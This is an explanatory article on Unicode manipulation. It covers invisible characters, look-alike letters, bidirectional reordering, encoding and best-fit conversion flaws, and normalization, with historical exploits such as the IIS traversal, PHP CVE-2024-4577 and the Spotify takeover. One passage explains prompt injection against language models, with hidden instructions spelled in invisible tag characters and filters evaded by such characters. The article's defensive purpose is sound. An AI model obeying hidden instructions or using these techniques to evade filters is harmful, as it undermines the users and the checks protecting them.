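# Unicode manipulation and its use against text-processing and language-model pipelines

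## How text is stored, displayed and read by a language model

Unicode manipulation means deliberately writing text whose stored characters differ from what a person sees or a program expects. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number. Nearly all software uses it, but programs decode, compare, display and split those numbers by different rules, so a person, a spam filter and a language model may each read different text in the same message.

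The practice is older than language models, and its simplest form does not need Unicode. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis (Boucher, 2024), traces it to July 2000, when fraudsters collected PayPal passwords at a web address that used a capital I in place of the lowercase l in the real one. By 2018 the developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, were discussing invisible characters that had turned up in extortion emails. Engineers knew about such tricks but did not worry much about them. Since then, programs have taken over much of the reading. They translate, rank and moderate text, and language models also act on instructions they find in it.

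### Numbers, bytes and shapes

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. In Unicode, each number is a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. For example, U+0041 is the capital Latin A and U+0430 is the small Cyrillic а. There are 1,114,112 possible code points. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the standard, counts 172,808 characters in Version 18.0, which it released in September (*Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*, 2026).

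Files and networks carry bytes, so software uses an encoding, a rule for writing each code point as bytes. The most common encoding is UTF-8, which 97% of the ten million most visited websites used in 2021. It uses one byte for each of the 128 characters of ASCII, the old American code for unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Accented Latin letters, Greek and Cyrillic take two bytes each, most other characters in everyday use take three, and everything above U+FFFF, including most emoji, takes four. UTF-16 uses one two-byte unit for code points up to U+FFFF and two units for those above. Both encodings cover all of Unicode, and software can convert between them without loss if the bytes are well formed.

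The shapes on a screen are glyphs, which come from fonts. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, explains that Unicode numbers characters and leaves their drawing to font makers. Characters and glyphs do not match one to one. An Arabic letter has up to four glyphs, depending on its place in the word, while many fonts draw the letters f and i as one joined glyph. The standard requires programs to keep text legible, but they may draw the same text differently. As a result, nobody can tell with certainty from a picture of text which code points produced it.

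A g with two dots above it looks like one character, but Unicode stores it as a plain g and a separate mark, U+0308, that the display software places on top. Such a unit is called a grapheme cluster. In its annex on dividing up text, the Unicode Consortium (2026) calls these clusters a best-effort approximation to what users perceive as characters, and warns that a single cluster can be of any length. A web form that accepts up to 300 grapheme clusters therefore doesn't limit how much data it stores, so the Consortium suggests adding a limit in bytes.

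### One emoji, four lengths

The emoji for a family of two adults and a child illustrates these units together. Stewart (2022) proposed its code points in *Family Emoji Redesign*, on behalf of the Consortium's emoji subcommittee. The sizes in the other two columns follow from the encoding rules.

| Code point | Character | UTF-16 units | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+1F9D1 | adult | 2 | 4 |
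| U+200D | zero-width joiner | 1 | 3 |
| U+1F9D1 | adult | 2 | 4 |
| U+200D | zero-width joiner | 1 | 3 |
| U+1F9D2 | child | 2 | 4 |
| Total: 5 code points | 1 grapheme cluster | 8 | 18 |

All four lengths are correct. A person sees one symbol. Python counts code points and reports a length of five, while JavaScript counts UTF-16 units and reports eight. The symbol adds 18 bytes to a file on disk. A program that cuts the text after seven UTF-16 units keeps only the first half of the code for the child, so the result is no longer valid text.

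The zero-width joiner is an invisible character that makes display software show the characters on either side of it as one glyph if the font has one. If the font has none, the software ignores the joiners and shows three separate people, according to the Unicode Consortium's draft standard *Unicode Emoji* (2026). The sender's phone and the recipient's can therefore show different pictures for the same 18 bytes, with no attacker involved.

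### Why Unicode allows the ambiguity

The same visible text can often be spelled with different code points. For example, é can be the single code point U+00E9 or the letter e followed by the accent U+0301, and the two look the same. Unicode allows this mainly for compatibility with older standards. Some of these stored ä as a single character and others as an a plus a mark, and Unicode undertook to convert text to and from the standards in wide use in 1993 without losing any distinction they made. Separate marks are also needed because some languages and notations use combinations that have no code point of their own. Compatibility with older character sets also explains the wide and narrow copies of letters in East Asian text and the separate codes for the positional forms of Arabic letters. Software can convert many of these duplicates into one standard form, a step called normalization,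 but the Unicode Consortium cannot remove them because it guarantees that an assigned character keeps its code point.

Look-alike letters exist because Unicode encodes each script separately. A letter has one code for all languages that share a script, so the French, German and English Y are the same character. The Latin o, the Cyrillic о and the Greek omicron have separate code points, although most fonts hardly distinguish them. Older encodings already separated the three. Merging letters by appearance would also make it harder to convert capitals to lowercase. For example, three capitals look like a D with a bar, but each has a different lowercase form.

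Invisible characters are also necessary in ordinary text. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, separates two letters that a font would otherwise join, and spellings in Bangla, Khmer and Malayalam use it inside a syllable. Variation selectors choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a black-and-white or coloured version of an emoji. A program that deletes all invisible characters will damage ordinary writing in these languages and split the family emoji into three people. However, in version 18.0 the Consortium advised software makers to make non-conformant variation selectors visible, because research had shown that runs of them can be used to attack AI applications.

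Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but English names and numbers within them run from left to right. Unicode stores all text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it, and the Bidirectional Algorithm arranges it for display using each character's built-in direction. This is occasionally not enough, for instance in a file name that mixes scripts and has no surrounding layout to indicate the direction. Unicode therefore supplies bidirectional controls, invisible characters that let a writer set the direction explicitly. Some of them override the natural direction of letters.

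### The two branches of the pipeline

For example, an assistant built on a language model may be asked to summarize a web page. The page arrives as bytes, which a decoder turns into code points. The software may then convert the text by lowercasing it, normalizing it or dropping some characters. Next, the text goes through a filter, which is any program that inspects text and passes, flags or blocks it. Filters range from lists of forbidden words to trained classifiers. Engineers call a filter on a language model's input or output a guardrail, and it is often a small model itself. Text that passes goes to the tokenizer, which cuts it into numbered units called tokens, and the model receives the token numbers. The order varies between products, and some run a filter before the conversion, which greatly affects what the filter can catch.

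A separate process displays the text to a person. It starts from the same code points, applies the control characters, puts the text in display order and fetches glyphs from a font. The model's pipeline includes none of these steps, so unless a developer adds a rendering step, the model has no access to the image the person sees. With the older translation and classification models at the centre of Boucher's thesis, the software could replace a whole word with a placeholder for unknown input if the word contained a character outside the model's vocabulary, even though it looked normal on screen.

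Boucher's attacks exploit this difference between the displayed text and the text that a model processes. More generally, an attack is possible wherever two readers derive different text from the same bytes. A reader here is any person or program that turns bytes into text and acts on the result. The two readers could be a human moderator and a model, a guardrail and the model behind it (which may have different tokenizers), or a filter that checks text before conversion and a database that stores it afterwards.

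A difference in code points helps an attacker only if it changes some decision. Programs routinely encode é in two different ways, and the usual harm is a failed search. A filter that checks text against a list of forbidden words is more vulnerable. It compares code points, so one invisible character in the middle of a forbidden word is enough to prevent a match, even though a person still reads the same word. Whether the model behind the filter recognizes the word depends on its tokenizer and training.

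### Four kinds of imperceptible change

Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot sorted these differences into four classes in their 2022 paper *Bad Characters*, which became a chapter of the thesis. They call a change imperceptible if a standards-compliant program draws the text exactly as before, or if the average reader of a common font would not notice the difference. Later work has adopted the scheme. For example, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies all four classes to program code given to GPT models to interpret.

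Invisible characters are valid code points that appear as nothing on screen and take up no space. Boucher gives the example of "123" followed by 97 zero-width non-joiners, a string that looks three characters long but has a length of 100. A rare character that the font lacks does not count as invisible, because most software draws an empty box in its place.

In a look-alike attack, the attacker replaces a letter with another that has the same or nearly the same glyph. A search for "paypal" in Latin letters won't find the word spelled with a Cyrillic а. The trick depends on the font, but few common fonts display the two letters differently.

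Reordering attacks use bidirectional control characters to display text in a different order from the one in which it is stored. In Boucher's example, a payment instruction displays the account number 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, preceded by a control character that reverses them on screen. A translation program processes the stored digits, so the French version gives the account number as 4321. The attack depends only on how the display software implements the Bidirectional Algorithm, not on the font, and most mature implementations behave alike.

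Deletions, the fourth class, add characters to the text along with a control character that hides them. For example, an x followed by a backspace can appear in the middle of a word, and a model will process both characters even though a person can't see them.

### Why deletions rarely travel

The deletion characters, backspace (U+0008), delete (U+007F) and carriage return (U+000D), originally controlled teleprinters and punched tape. They entered ASCII in the 1960s and passed from there into Unicode. On a display that still implements them, a backspace moves the writing position back by one, and the next letter replaces the one already there. A carriage return moves the writing position to the start of the line. If a text consists of "Hello", a space, a carriage return and "Goodbye World", the second phrase overwrites the first and the screen shows only "Goodbye World".

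It is less clear how many displays still act on deletion characters such as the backspace. The thesis describes deletion attacks as generally independent of the platform. The website *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, where the same four researchers present their paper, calls them platform-dependent and gives text printed by a Python program as an example of where they work. The website's account fits the Unicode standard better. Unicode sets aside 65 code points for control codes but defines the behaviour of only a few and leaves the rest to other standards, so each program that displays text has some freedom in how it handles a backspace.

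Copying is the greater obstacle to using deletions. When a person copies text from the screen, most systems leave the deleted characters off the clipboard, so the pasted text is clean. An attacker therefore usually has to send the code points directly to the target, for instance through a programming interface. This is not very difficult for someone trying to get an abusive post past a moderation system, but it rules out most attacks that rely on the victim to copy and paste the altered text.

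The other classes can survive transmission. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam detection for text messages, found that invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact over both SMS and the newer RCS standard, and that they looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. The study limited its imperceptible attacks to these two classes.

### What an attacker can gain

The four classes describe how a change is hidden, and any of them can serve several purposes. Boucher treats a text-processing system as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), and the attacker's alteration as a function *p*. An attack on integrity succeeds if the altered text looks the same but produces a different output, so that *f*(*p*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*). In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular output *t*, so that *f*(*p*(*x*)) = *t*. The attacker can see the system's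 output but not its inner workings, like any paying customer of a commercial service.

Evading a check is an integrity attack on a filter. In one of Boucher's examples, a classifier rated an insult 96.8% likely to be toxic, but only 8.2% after a few deletion characters were inserted. Changing an output, as with the account number above, is the same attack on a system that produces text. The definition also includes a budget *b*, an upper limit on the distance between *x* and *p*(*x*). In attacks on image classifiers, the budget keeps the change too small to notice. Boucher argues that it hardly restrains an attacker who is changing text, because a hundred invisible characters are no easier to see than one. They do make the text longer, though, so a limit on bytes would catch them.

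Altered letters can hide content from a search engine or from a person. An engine that compares code points will not return a page for a name if every mention of that name on the page contains an altered letter. An altered spelling can also steer people towards chosen pages and away from the normal results. Boucher describes a fraudster who praises an unproven drug on several websites, using the same altered spelling of its name each time, and then posts that spelling on social media. People who copy the name into a search engine find the fraudster's pages at the top, while those who retype it get the normal results.

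Language models give attackers another reason to hide text from people. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will process, such as a web page or an email, to override what the user or developer asked for. A person reading the content may notice visible instructions. Invisible characters can spell out hidden instructions as well as disrupt words. The Unicode block of tag characters includes an invisible copy of each printable ASCII character, which is enough to write whole English sentences.

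The remaining goal is to slow a system down. Boucher calls this an attack on availability and defines it by the running-time condition time(*f*(*p*(*x*))) > time(*f*(*x*)). Invisible characters lengthen the input and give the model more steps to compute. If the length has to stay the same, the attacker can choose look-alikes that take longer to process than the letters they replace. One such message adds little load, but a large number sent at once could make a shared service slow or unusable for other users.

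## Decoding bytes and converting between encodings

After a program decodes bytes into code points, later steps may convert the text again, for instance into UTF-16 for Windows or into an older character set for an old program. Any of these conversions can change which characters the text contains, so a security check that runs before the last one may examine different characters from the ones the program finally uses.

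### UTF-8 bit by bit

The first bits of a UTF-8 byte show its role. A byte that starts with 0 is a complete ASCII character. A byte that starts with 110, 1110 or 11110 begins a sequence of two, three or four bytes, and every later byte in the sequence starts with 10. The remaining bits, marked x in the table, hold the code point.

| Code points | Bit pattern | Forbidden because a shorter form exists |
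|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx | nothing |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | first byte C0 or C1 |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | E0, then a byte below A0 |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | F0, then a byte below 90 |

The Cyrillic а has the UTF-8 bytes D0 B0, or 11010000 10110000 in binary. The decoder removes the leading 110 from the first byte and 10 from the second, then joins the remaining bits, 10000 and 110000. The result is 10000110000, which is 430 in hexadecimal, so the letter is U+0430.

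The same arithmetic works on bytes that no correct encoder would write. C0 AF is 11000000 10101111 in binary. Removing the markers leaves 00000 and 101111, which combine to make 2F, the code point of the slash. The correct encoding of a slash is the single byte 2F. C0 AF is an overlong form, which pads the number with leading zeros to fill a longer sequence. A program that searches the bytes for 2F won't find it, but a decoder that accepts overlong forms will still produce a slash.

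### How an overlong slash got past a web server

A web server has to keep visitors inside the folders that hold the website. In a file path, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so the server must refuse addresses that use them to leave those folders. Microsoft's IIS 4.0 and 5.0 refused such addresses in their ordinary form but accepted them if an attacker encoded them with certain Unicode characters, according to CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000).

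The attack first appeared in an anonymous forum post, and other people could not reproduce it. In *iis-unicode.txt*, the pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000) reported that it worked on a dozen servers with foreign character sets but not on his own. He then wrote a script that tried 65,535 two-byte combinations. The two that worked on his server were overlong forms of the slash and the backslash. He concluded that IIS checked the path before decoding these bytes.

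An attacker could read, change or delete files and run programs with the rights of an ordinary logged-in user, though only on the drive that held the web folders. Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (2000) explains that a patch from that August for a different flaw already fixed this one by treating the malformed address as invalid. A later patch for IIS 5.0 exposed servers to the attack again, and Microsoft issued a corrected version.

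Weimer (2000), replying on the same mailing list, also blamed the decoder, because overlong sequences were already invalid under the internet specification of UTF-8. A strict decoder would have stopped the attack even with the check in the wrong place.

The Unicode Standard was more lenient at the time. Version 3.0 forbade programs to write overlong forms but not to read them, and it allowed implementers to skip the check to keep the conversion simple. Two days before Microsoft published its bulletin, Davis (2000), in *UTF-8 and "Shortest Form"*, proposed that programs be forbidden to read them as well. The change took effect on 9 November. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) justifies it with a general version of the IIS failure, in which one process checks the text without looking for overlong forms and a second process decodes them into characters that the first should have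 caught.

The current standard lists every valid byte sequence, which rules out overlong forms. A two-byte sequence that starts with C0 or C1 can encode only code points up to U+007F, which fit in one byte, so C0 and C1 never occur in valid UTF-8. Limits on the byte after E0 or F0 likewise exclude overlong three- and four-byte forms.

### Three ways to handle invalid bytes

Unicode calls a byte sequence that breaks these rules ill-formed. Such sequences also arise without an attacker, for instance when a program cuts a file in the middle of a character, and language models can produce them too. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for software to handle input it cannot represent: fail, drop the bad part or replace it. UTF-8 decoders often replace it with U+FFFD, the replacement character, which usually appears as a question mark in a black diamond.

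Rejecting the input is the strictest way to handle invalid bytes, but the user then loses the whole document over one damaged byte. Dropping the invalid bytes is the dangerous option because it can create text that an earlier filter would have blocked. Suppose a filter blocks the word "casino" and a message contains "cas", the byte FF and "ino". The filter finds no match in the raw bytes. If the decoder then silently drops FF, which is never valid in UTF-8, the next program receives "casino". Replacing FF with U+FFFD keeps the halves apart, as long as no later step deletes U+FFFD.

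Unicode 10.0 also listed filtering out the bad code unit as an acceptable response to a decoding error. In *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, Sivonen (2018) asked the Unicode Consortium to remove that advice. He pointed out that a web page mixes text with program code, so deleting an error could join the text on either side into working code. The Consortium now strongly discourages silent deletion for the same reason.

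A decoder can also err by replacing too many bytes. The byte C2 starts a two-byte character, but in the sequence C2 41 42 the next byte is a plain A, which cannot complete it. The decoder must return U+FFFD, A and B. If it replaced the A along with the C2, an attacker could use a stray byte to hide the character after it, such as a quotation mark or bracket that a program depends on.

Decoders have more freedom over how many replacement characters they insert. For the bytes F0 80 80 41, the standard allows a decoder to return either one U+FFFD or three before the final A. In May 2017, according to *How Many REPLACEMENT CHARACTERs?*, the committee behind the standard accepted a proposal to merge more of these bad bytes into a single replacement character, but the standard now describes the practice used in the web's encoding standard, where each byte of an overlong form gets its own. Two conforming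 decoders can therefore produce texts of different lengths from the same damaged input. If one program records the position of a word and another uses that position to find it, the second may look in the wrong place.

### Half a character in UTF-16

UTF-16 has its own kind of ill-formed text. It encodes code points above U+FFFF as pairs of units called surrogates. Unicode reserves 2,048 values for them, with D800 to DBFF for the first unit and DC00 to DFFF for the second.

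To encode U+1F9D2, the child in the family emoji, as a surrogate pair, the encoder subtracts 10000 (in hexadecimal), which leaves F9D2, and writes this as a 20-bit number. It then adds the first ten bits, 03E, to D800 and the last ten, 1D2, to DC00, which gives D83E DDD2. Twenty bits can represent 1,048,576 values, exactly the number of code points above U+FFFF.

An unpaired surrogate does not represent a character. The family emoji cut after seven code units ends in an unpaired D83E, and attaching the missing unit later restores the character that was split. The Unicode Standard gives a similar example of two ill-formed strings that make valid text when joined. A filter that inspects a message in pieces can therefore miss a character that exists only after the pieces are joined.

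Strict UTF-8 cannot contain surrogates. Early versions of Unicode tolerated a six-byte form that encoded each half of a surrogate pair separately. Like an overlong form, this gave the same character a second encoding. The standard has forbidden decoders to interpret the six-byte form since version 3.2.

Unpaired surrogates still get into programs through JSON, a format that web services use to exchange data. A JSON file can represent any code point, including half of a surrogate pair, as an escape code made of ASCII characters. The file is then valid UTF-8, and the problem appears only when a program interprets the escape code. Bray and Hoffman warn in *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* (RFC 9839), an internet standard from August 2025, that the result is unpredictable. Some JSON libraries silently produce ill-formed UTF-8 from such input, and two functions in the same programming language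 can behave differently.

### The wrong character set

A decoder also has to use the encoding the text was written in. Web pages and emails usually declare it, but the declaration may be wrong, and the bytes are often valid in more than one encoding. In UTF-16, for example, the bytes 00 4D represent the letter M if the more significant byte comes first, and the Chinese character U+4D00 if it comes second.

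Most such mistakes only garble the text. TrustedSec's *Character Assassination* (2017) describes a common one, in which software reads text in Microsoft's Windows-1252 encoding as the older standard ISO 8859-1. The two Western European character sets are nearly the same, but Windows-1252 has printable characters, such as curly quotation marks, where ISO 8859-1 has control codes.

The consequences can be more serious with older East Asian encodings. In Shift-JIS, a Japanese encoding, certain bytes mark the start of a two-byte character. If a decoder wrongly treats text as Shift-JIS, it may combine one of these bytes with an ordinary quotation mark that follows it. The quotation mark then disappears from the decoded text, although a program using another encoding still detects it. Sivonen therefore recommended the web standard's rule that if the pair is not a valid character, the decoder must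 process the ASCII byte again on its own.

A security product can make a similar mistake if it does not recognize an encoding that the web server accepts. *Is Unicode Safe?* recounts that in 2007, some Cisco devices that inspected web traffic did not properly decode addresses written in one such encoding, so they could miss a harmful address. As with IIS, the server acted on different text from what the check had examined.

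### Best-fit conversion

Windows is designed to change even valid text in some conversions. It stores text internally as UTF-16, but many programs still request it in an older character set, which Windows calls a code page, such as 1252 for Western European languages or 932 for Japanese. If the program's code page lacks a character, Windows may substitute one that looks or seems similar, a process called best-fit conversion.

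*WorstFit* (Tsai and Splitline, 2025) gives the example of the string √π⁷≤∞, which becomes "vp7=8" on an English-language system. The substitutions follow no general formula and vary by code page. The yen sign becomes a backslash on a Japanese system and a capital Y on a Central European one, but stays unchanged on most other code pages. Two conference talks, in 2008 and 2009, had already mentioned the behaviour as a way around simple filters. Tsai and Splitline showed that it affects many Windows programs, including many whose developers never asked for a conversion. For example, a C program that starts from the usual main function automatically receives its arguments through the old interface.

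They came across the problem while studying PHP, a language that many websites run on. In a mode called PHP-CGI, the web server starts PHP as a separate program for each request. In 2012 researchers had found that the Apache web server passed part of the web address to PHP as a command-line argument. If that part began with a hyphen, PHP treated it as an option, so an attacker could read the site's source code or run commands. PHP's developers made the program ignore options whenever the text started with a hyphen, and this fix worked for twelve years.

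CVE-2024-4577, which Tsai and Splitline reported in May 2024, let attackers bypass this check with a soft hyphen, U+00AD. A soft hyphen marks where a word may break at the end of a line. The check let it through because it is a different character from an ordinary hyphen. On systems set to Japanese or Chinese, Windows then converted it into an ordinary hyphen, and PHP treated what followed as options, so attackers could again run their own code on the server. PHP fixed the flaw in June 2024, in versions 8.1.29, 8.2.20 and 8.3.8. Attackers began to exploit it within days, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the same month.

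### Escaping too early

Best-fit conversion also undermines escaping, the standard way to pass a user's text safely to another program. Windows passes a new program its arguments as one string, which the program splits at spaces outside quotation marks. A careful developer therefore puts the user's text in quotation marks and escapes any quotation mark within it.

A fullwidth quotation mark, the wide version from East Asian typography, needs no escaping because it has no special meaning. But if the receiving program uses the old interface, many code pages turn it into an ordinary quotation mark, and the user's text can then end its own argument early and add new ones. Japanese and Korean code pages don't convert the fullwidth mark this way, but they do convert the yen or won sign into a backslash, which can cancel the backslash that the developer's software added as an escape. In both cases,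 the software escapes the text correctly but does so before the conversion.

File names and web addresses can be exploited in the same way. Cuckoo Sandbox is a tool that runs suspected malware in isolation. On a Japanese system, the conversion turned yen signs in a submitted file's name into folder separators, so the name pointed to a file elsewhere on the analysis machine. Tsai and Splitline used this to obtain secrets and run code on that machine. Cuckoo's developers had stopped maintaining it years earlier, and the last official version remained vulnerable. In a hypothetical example, a web server blocks every address that contains "admin". An attacker gets past the block by writing the word with an à, which the conversion changes to a plain a before the address reaches a Perl program behind the server.

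Tsai and Splitline reported problems in 14 programs. By January 2025, four of their reports, on PHP, Microsoft Excel, Apache Subversion and the version-control program Perforce, had led to official vulnerability numbers. The flaw in the remote-login program PuTTY had been fixed, and Oracle's fix for Java was pending. Developers refused to fix the problems described in five reports, including those on Perl, the download tool curl and Microsoft's archive program, tar.

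The dispute was about who is responsible. Microsoft argued that a program which puts untrusted text on a command line is already vulnerable, and that a technique for exploiting it is not a separate flaw. Curl's author called his program a victim of Windows. Tsai and Splitline replied that modern web applications can hardly avoid passing on user input. Their argument is stronger than Microsoft's when the developer escaped the text properly, because another program converts the text later and the developer cannot prevent it. Microsoft eventually added a warning to the documentation for only one of the functions involved.

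NIST's *CVE-2025-71316*, published in the US vulnerability database in June 2026, describes a newer case of the same weakness in sqldiff, a Windows tool from the SQLite database project. A crafted argument could make sqldiff load an attacker's code. SQLite fixed the flaw around 26 December 2025.

A developer can avoid the conversion by using the Unicode versions of the Windows functions, but this may mean rewriting all the code that handles arguments. Windows also has a setting that makes UTF-8 the code page for the whole system. In early 2025 it was still a test feature and was off on most installations.

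### Which code points to refuse

Strict decoding does not make every code point suitable for a text field. Bray and Hoffman call three groups problematic because they can never represent useful text. Surrogates are one group. The second consists of the old control codes except tab, newline and carriage return. The third is the 66 noncharacters, code points such as U+FFFF that Unicode permanently sets aside for programs' internal use. The three groups contain 2,176 code points in all. RFC 9839 defines three sets of permitted characters that other specifications can adopt by name:

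| Permitted set | Surrogates | Old control codes | Noncharacters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode Scalars | refused | allowed | allowed |
| XML Characters | refused | refused below U+0020 | U+FFFE and U+FFFF refused |
| Unicode Assignables | refused | refused | refused |

Software that encounters a forbidden code point should reject the text or replace the code point with a placeholder. Bray and Hoffman call silent deletion a known security risk. The restriction applies to the data after the program interprets escape codes, so an attacker cannot avoid it by writing a surrogate as a JSON escape code.

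Even the strictest set stops few of the attacks in Boucher's four classes. It excludes backspace and delete, two of the three deletion characters, but allows zero-width characters, bidirectional controls, tag characters and every look-alike letter. Bray and Hoffman describe their definition as a low bar and refer designers of text meant for people to a stricter framework, PRECIS. The internationalization group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) had doubts about adding another document. In W3C's *Last Call* review of the draft, the group's chair wrote that many standards already addressed similar issues and needed harmonizing. RFC 9839 recommends the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* as a survey of the subject, but the Consortium has not maintained that report since 2014 and warns that parts may mislead.

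### Check after the last conversion

IIS, PHP and the escaped command lines all failed because a conversion followed the check. The check *F* examines the text *x*, but the program acts on *c*(*x*), the output of a later conversion *c*. Checking *x* is therefore safe only if *c* never turns text that *F* accepts into text that *F* would reject. Best-fit conversion breaks this condition when it turns a harmless character into a hyphen, a slash or a quotation mark.

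Programs should therefore finish all conversions before checking the result, but this rule is harder to follow in a large system. *Is Unicode Safe?* describes a program that escapes a user's input, converts fullwidth characters to ordinary ones and writes the result to a database. The conversion should come before the escaping, but the programmer who wrote the escaping may not know that another layer converts the text.

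Sometimes the last conversion happens in a program the developer does not control, such as a Windows tool that reads its arguments through the old interface. The caller then cannot check the converted text, but it can restrict input to characters that the conversion leaves unchanged, such as ASCII, and then apply the usual checks. This protects the command line but also rejects any customer's name that contains a Chinese character.

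## Normalization and case conversion

A website that accepts names in every script has to decide when two strings are the same name. Comparing code points is not enough, because é can be encoded in two ways and most people would take "Maria" and "maria" for the same user. Normalization solves the first problem and case conversion the second. Like the conversions in the previous section, both can turn a string that has passed a check into one that would have failed it.

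### Two kinds of equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the Unicode Standard, distinguishes canonical from compatibility equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences stand for the same character and should always look and behave alike. The two spellings of é are canonically equivalent, as are the Kelvin sign (U+212A) and the ordinary letter K.

Compatibility equivalence is looser than canonical equivalence because it allows characters to differ in appearance or use. It links the ligature ﬁ to the letters f and i, a fullwidth letter to its regular form, and a superscript 5 to a plain 5.

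Unicode defines four normalization forms. NFD splits characters into their canonical parts, and NFC splits them and then recombines them. NFKD and NFKC (K for "compatibility") do the same but also replace compatibility characters with their plain equivalents. None of the four forms changes ASCII text, and NFC also does not change accented Western European letters as most keyboards produce them. Web standards generally recommend NFC.

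### Decompose, sort, recompose

Suppose a text contains Ḋ, a D with a dot above (U+1E0A), followed by a separate dot below (U+0323). The normalization algorithm first decomposes the text as far as possible by looking up each character in a table and then looking up the results. This gives D, dot above, dot below.

Normalization then sorts the combining marks by a number called the combining class, which is 220 for the dot below and 230 for the dot above. The lower number goes first, so the order becomes D, dot below, dot above. Marks in different positions don't affect each other on screen, so either order means the same thing. Two marks in the same position, such as two accents above a letter, keep their order because it determines which one sits on top.

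NFD and NFKD stop there. NFC and NFKC then replace pairs of characters with single characters where possible. D and the dot below become Ḍ (U+1E0C), but no single character exists for Ḍ with a dot above, so the dot above stays separate. The text looks the same as it did at the start, but the dot built into the character is now the one below the D instead of the one above.

NFC does not recompose some characters after decomposing them. It replaces the Kelvin sign with K, the preferred form, and leaves the Devanagari letter qa, U+0958, as two code points.

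Normalizing text a second time changes nothing, and the Unicode Consortium guarantees that later versions of Unicode will give the same result, but only for characters that both versions contain. An older program may therefore leave a newer character unchanged when an up-to-date one would convert it. Programs can also disagree because many skip the full algorithm when a quick test suggests that the text is already normalized. Unicode 16.0 added characters, in scripts such as Kirat Rai, that can change when they follow certain others, and the Consortium warns that optimized programs may normalize these characters incorrectly.

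### What normalization repairs

The table shows what happens to six inputs. NFKC_Casefold, in the last column, is a separate conversion meant for comparing identifiers.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e and separate accent U+0301 | unchanged | é (U+00E9) | é (U+00E9) | é (U+00E9) |
| Kelvin sign U+212A | K | K | K | k |
| ﬁ ligature U+FB01 | unchanged | unchanged | fi | fi |
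| fullwidth A, U+FF21 | unchanged | unchanged | A | a |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| zero-width space U+200B | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |

NFKC normalization stops an attacker from hiding a forbidden word in fullwidth or superscript letters, as long as the filter runs afterwards. It does not change a Cyrillic а in "paypal". Catching such letters requires a separate table of look-alikes, which the Unicode Consortium uses in its skeleton method. A zero-width space in the middle of a word also survives all four normalization forms.

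NFKC_Casefold deletes the zero-width space and every other character that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, which means that software without support for the character should normally display nothing. The class includes zero-width characters, variation selectors, tag characters and bidirectional controls. The conversion replaces each character using a table that combines NFKC, case folding and this deletion, then normalizes the result to NFC. Like the silent deletion of invalid bytes, deleting these characters can join "cas" and "ino" into a forbidden word, so the filter has to run after the conversion.

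Both conversions also destroy information. Under NFKC, 2⁵ becomes 25, and 1¼ becomes 11⁄4, which reads as eleven quarters. NFKC_Casefold removes the joiners that some languages need for correct spelling. The Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD must not be applied blindly to arbitrary text. This warning also matters for language models, because some tokenizers normalize their input and developers may normalize training data. For a user name, it is safer to store what the person typed and compare a converted copy.

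### Lowercase, uppercase and case folding

Many programs ignore case when comparing strings by converting both to lowercase. Unicode provides case folding for this purpose, which maps related letters to a common form even where lowercasing would keep them distinct. In a Python example from UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding*, lowercasing the German word "Straße" preserves the ß, but case folding produces "strasse", which matches a folded "STRASSE".

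These are the results under Unicode's default rules, without special treatment for any language:

| Character | Lowercase | Uppercase | Case folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sharp s, ß | ß | SS | ss |
| Turkish dotless i, ı | ı | I | ı |
| Turkish dotted capital, İ | i and separate dot | İ | i and separate dot |
| old long s, ſ | ſ | S | s |
| Kelvin sign | k | Kelvin sign | k |
| Greek final sigma, ς | ς | Σ | σ |

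Two strings can match in uppercase but not in lowercase. The dotless ı and the ordinary i both become I in uppercase, but stay different in lowercase and after case folding. If one component uppercases names and another lowercases them, and a new name differs from an existing one only in these letters, the first component will treat the new name as taken and the second will treat it as available.

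Dürst points out in his slides that case can also depend on the language and on the surrounding letters. In Turkish, the capital of i is İ and the lowercase of I is ı. If a filter runs on a computer with Turkish settings, lowercasing "CASINO" may give "casıno", and a search for "casino" will find nothing. A developer testing on an English system would not see the failure. A capital Greek sigma becomes ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere, so lowercasing a word in two pieces can give a different result from lowercasing it whole. For security checks, programs should use default case folding, which does not depend on the computer's language settings or on neighbouring letters.

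### Spotify: the same conversion applied twice

In 2013 Spotify described an attack from some years earlier. A user wrote on the company's support forum that he and a friend could hijack accounts. The forum manager challenged him to take over the manager's account, and within minutes the account had a new playlist and a new password.

Spotify kept both the user name a person chose and a canonical version for comparison. To take over the account "bigbird", an attacker registered the same name in small raised capitals. Spotify's conversion function turned this into "BIGBIRD". Existing canonical names were all lowercase, so none matched and registration succeeded. The attacker then requested a password reset, and Spotify sent the link to the address on the new account. When the attacker used the link, the software applied the function again, converting "BIGBIRD" to "bigbird", and set the new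 password on the victim's account.

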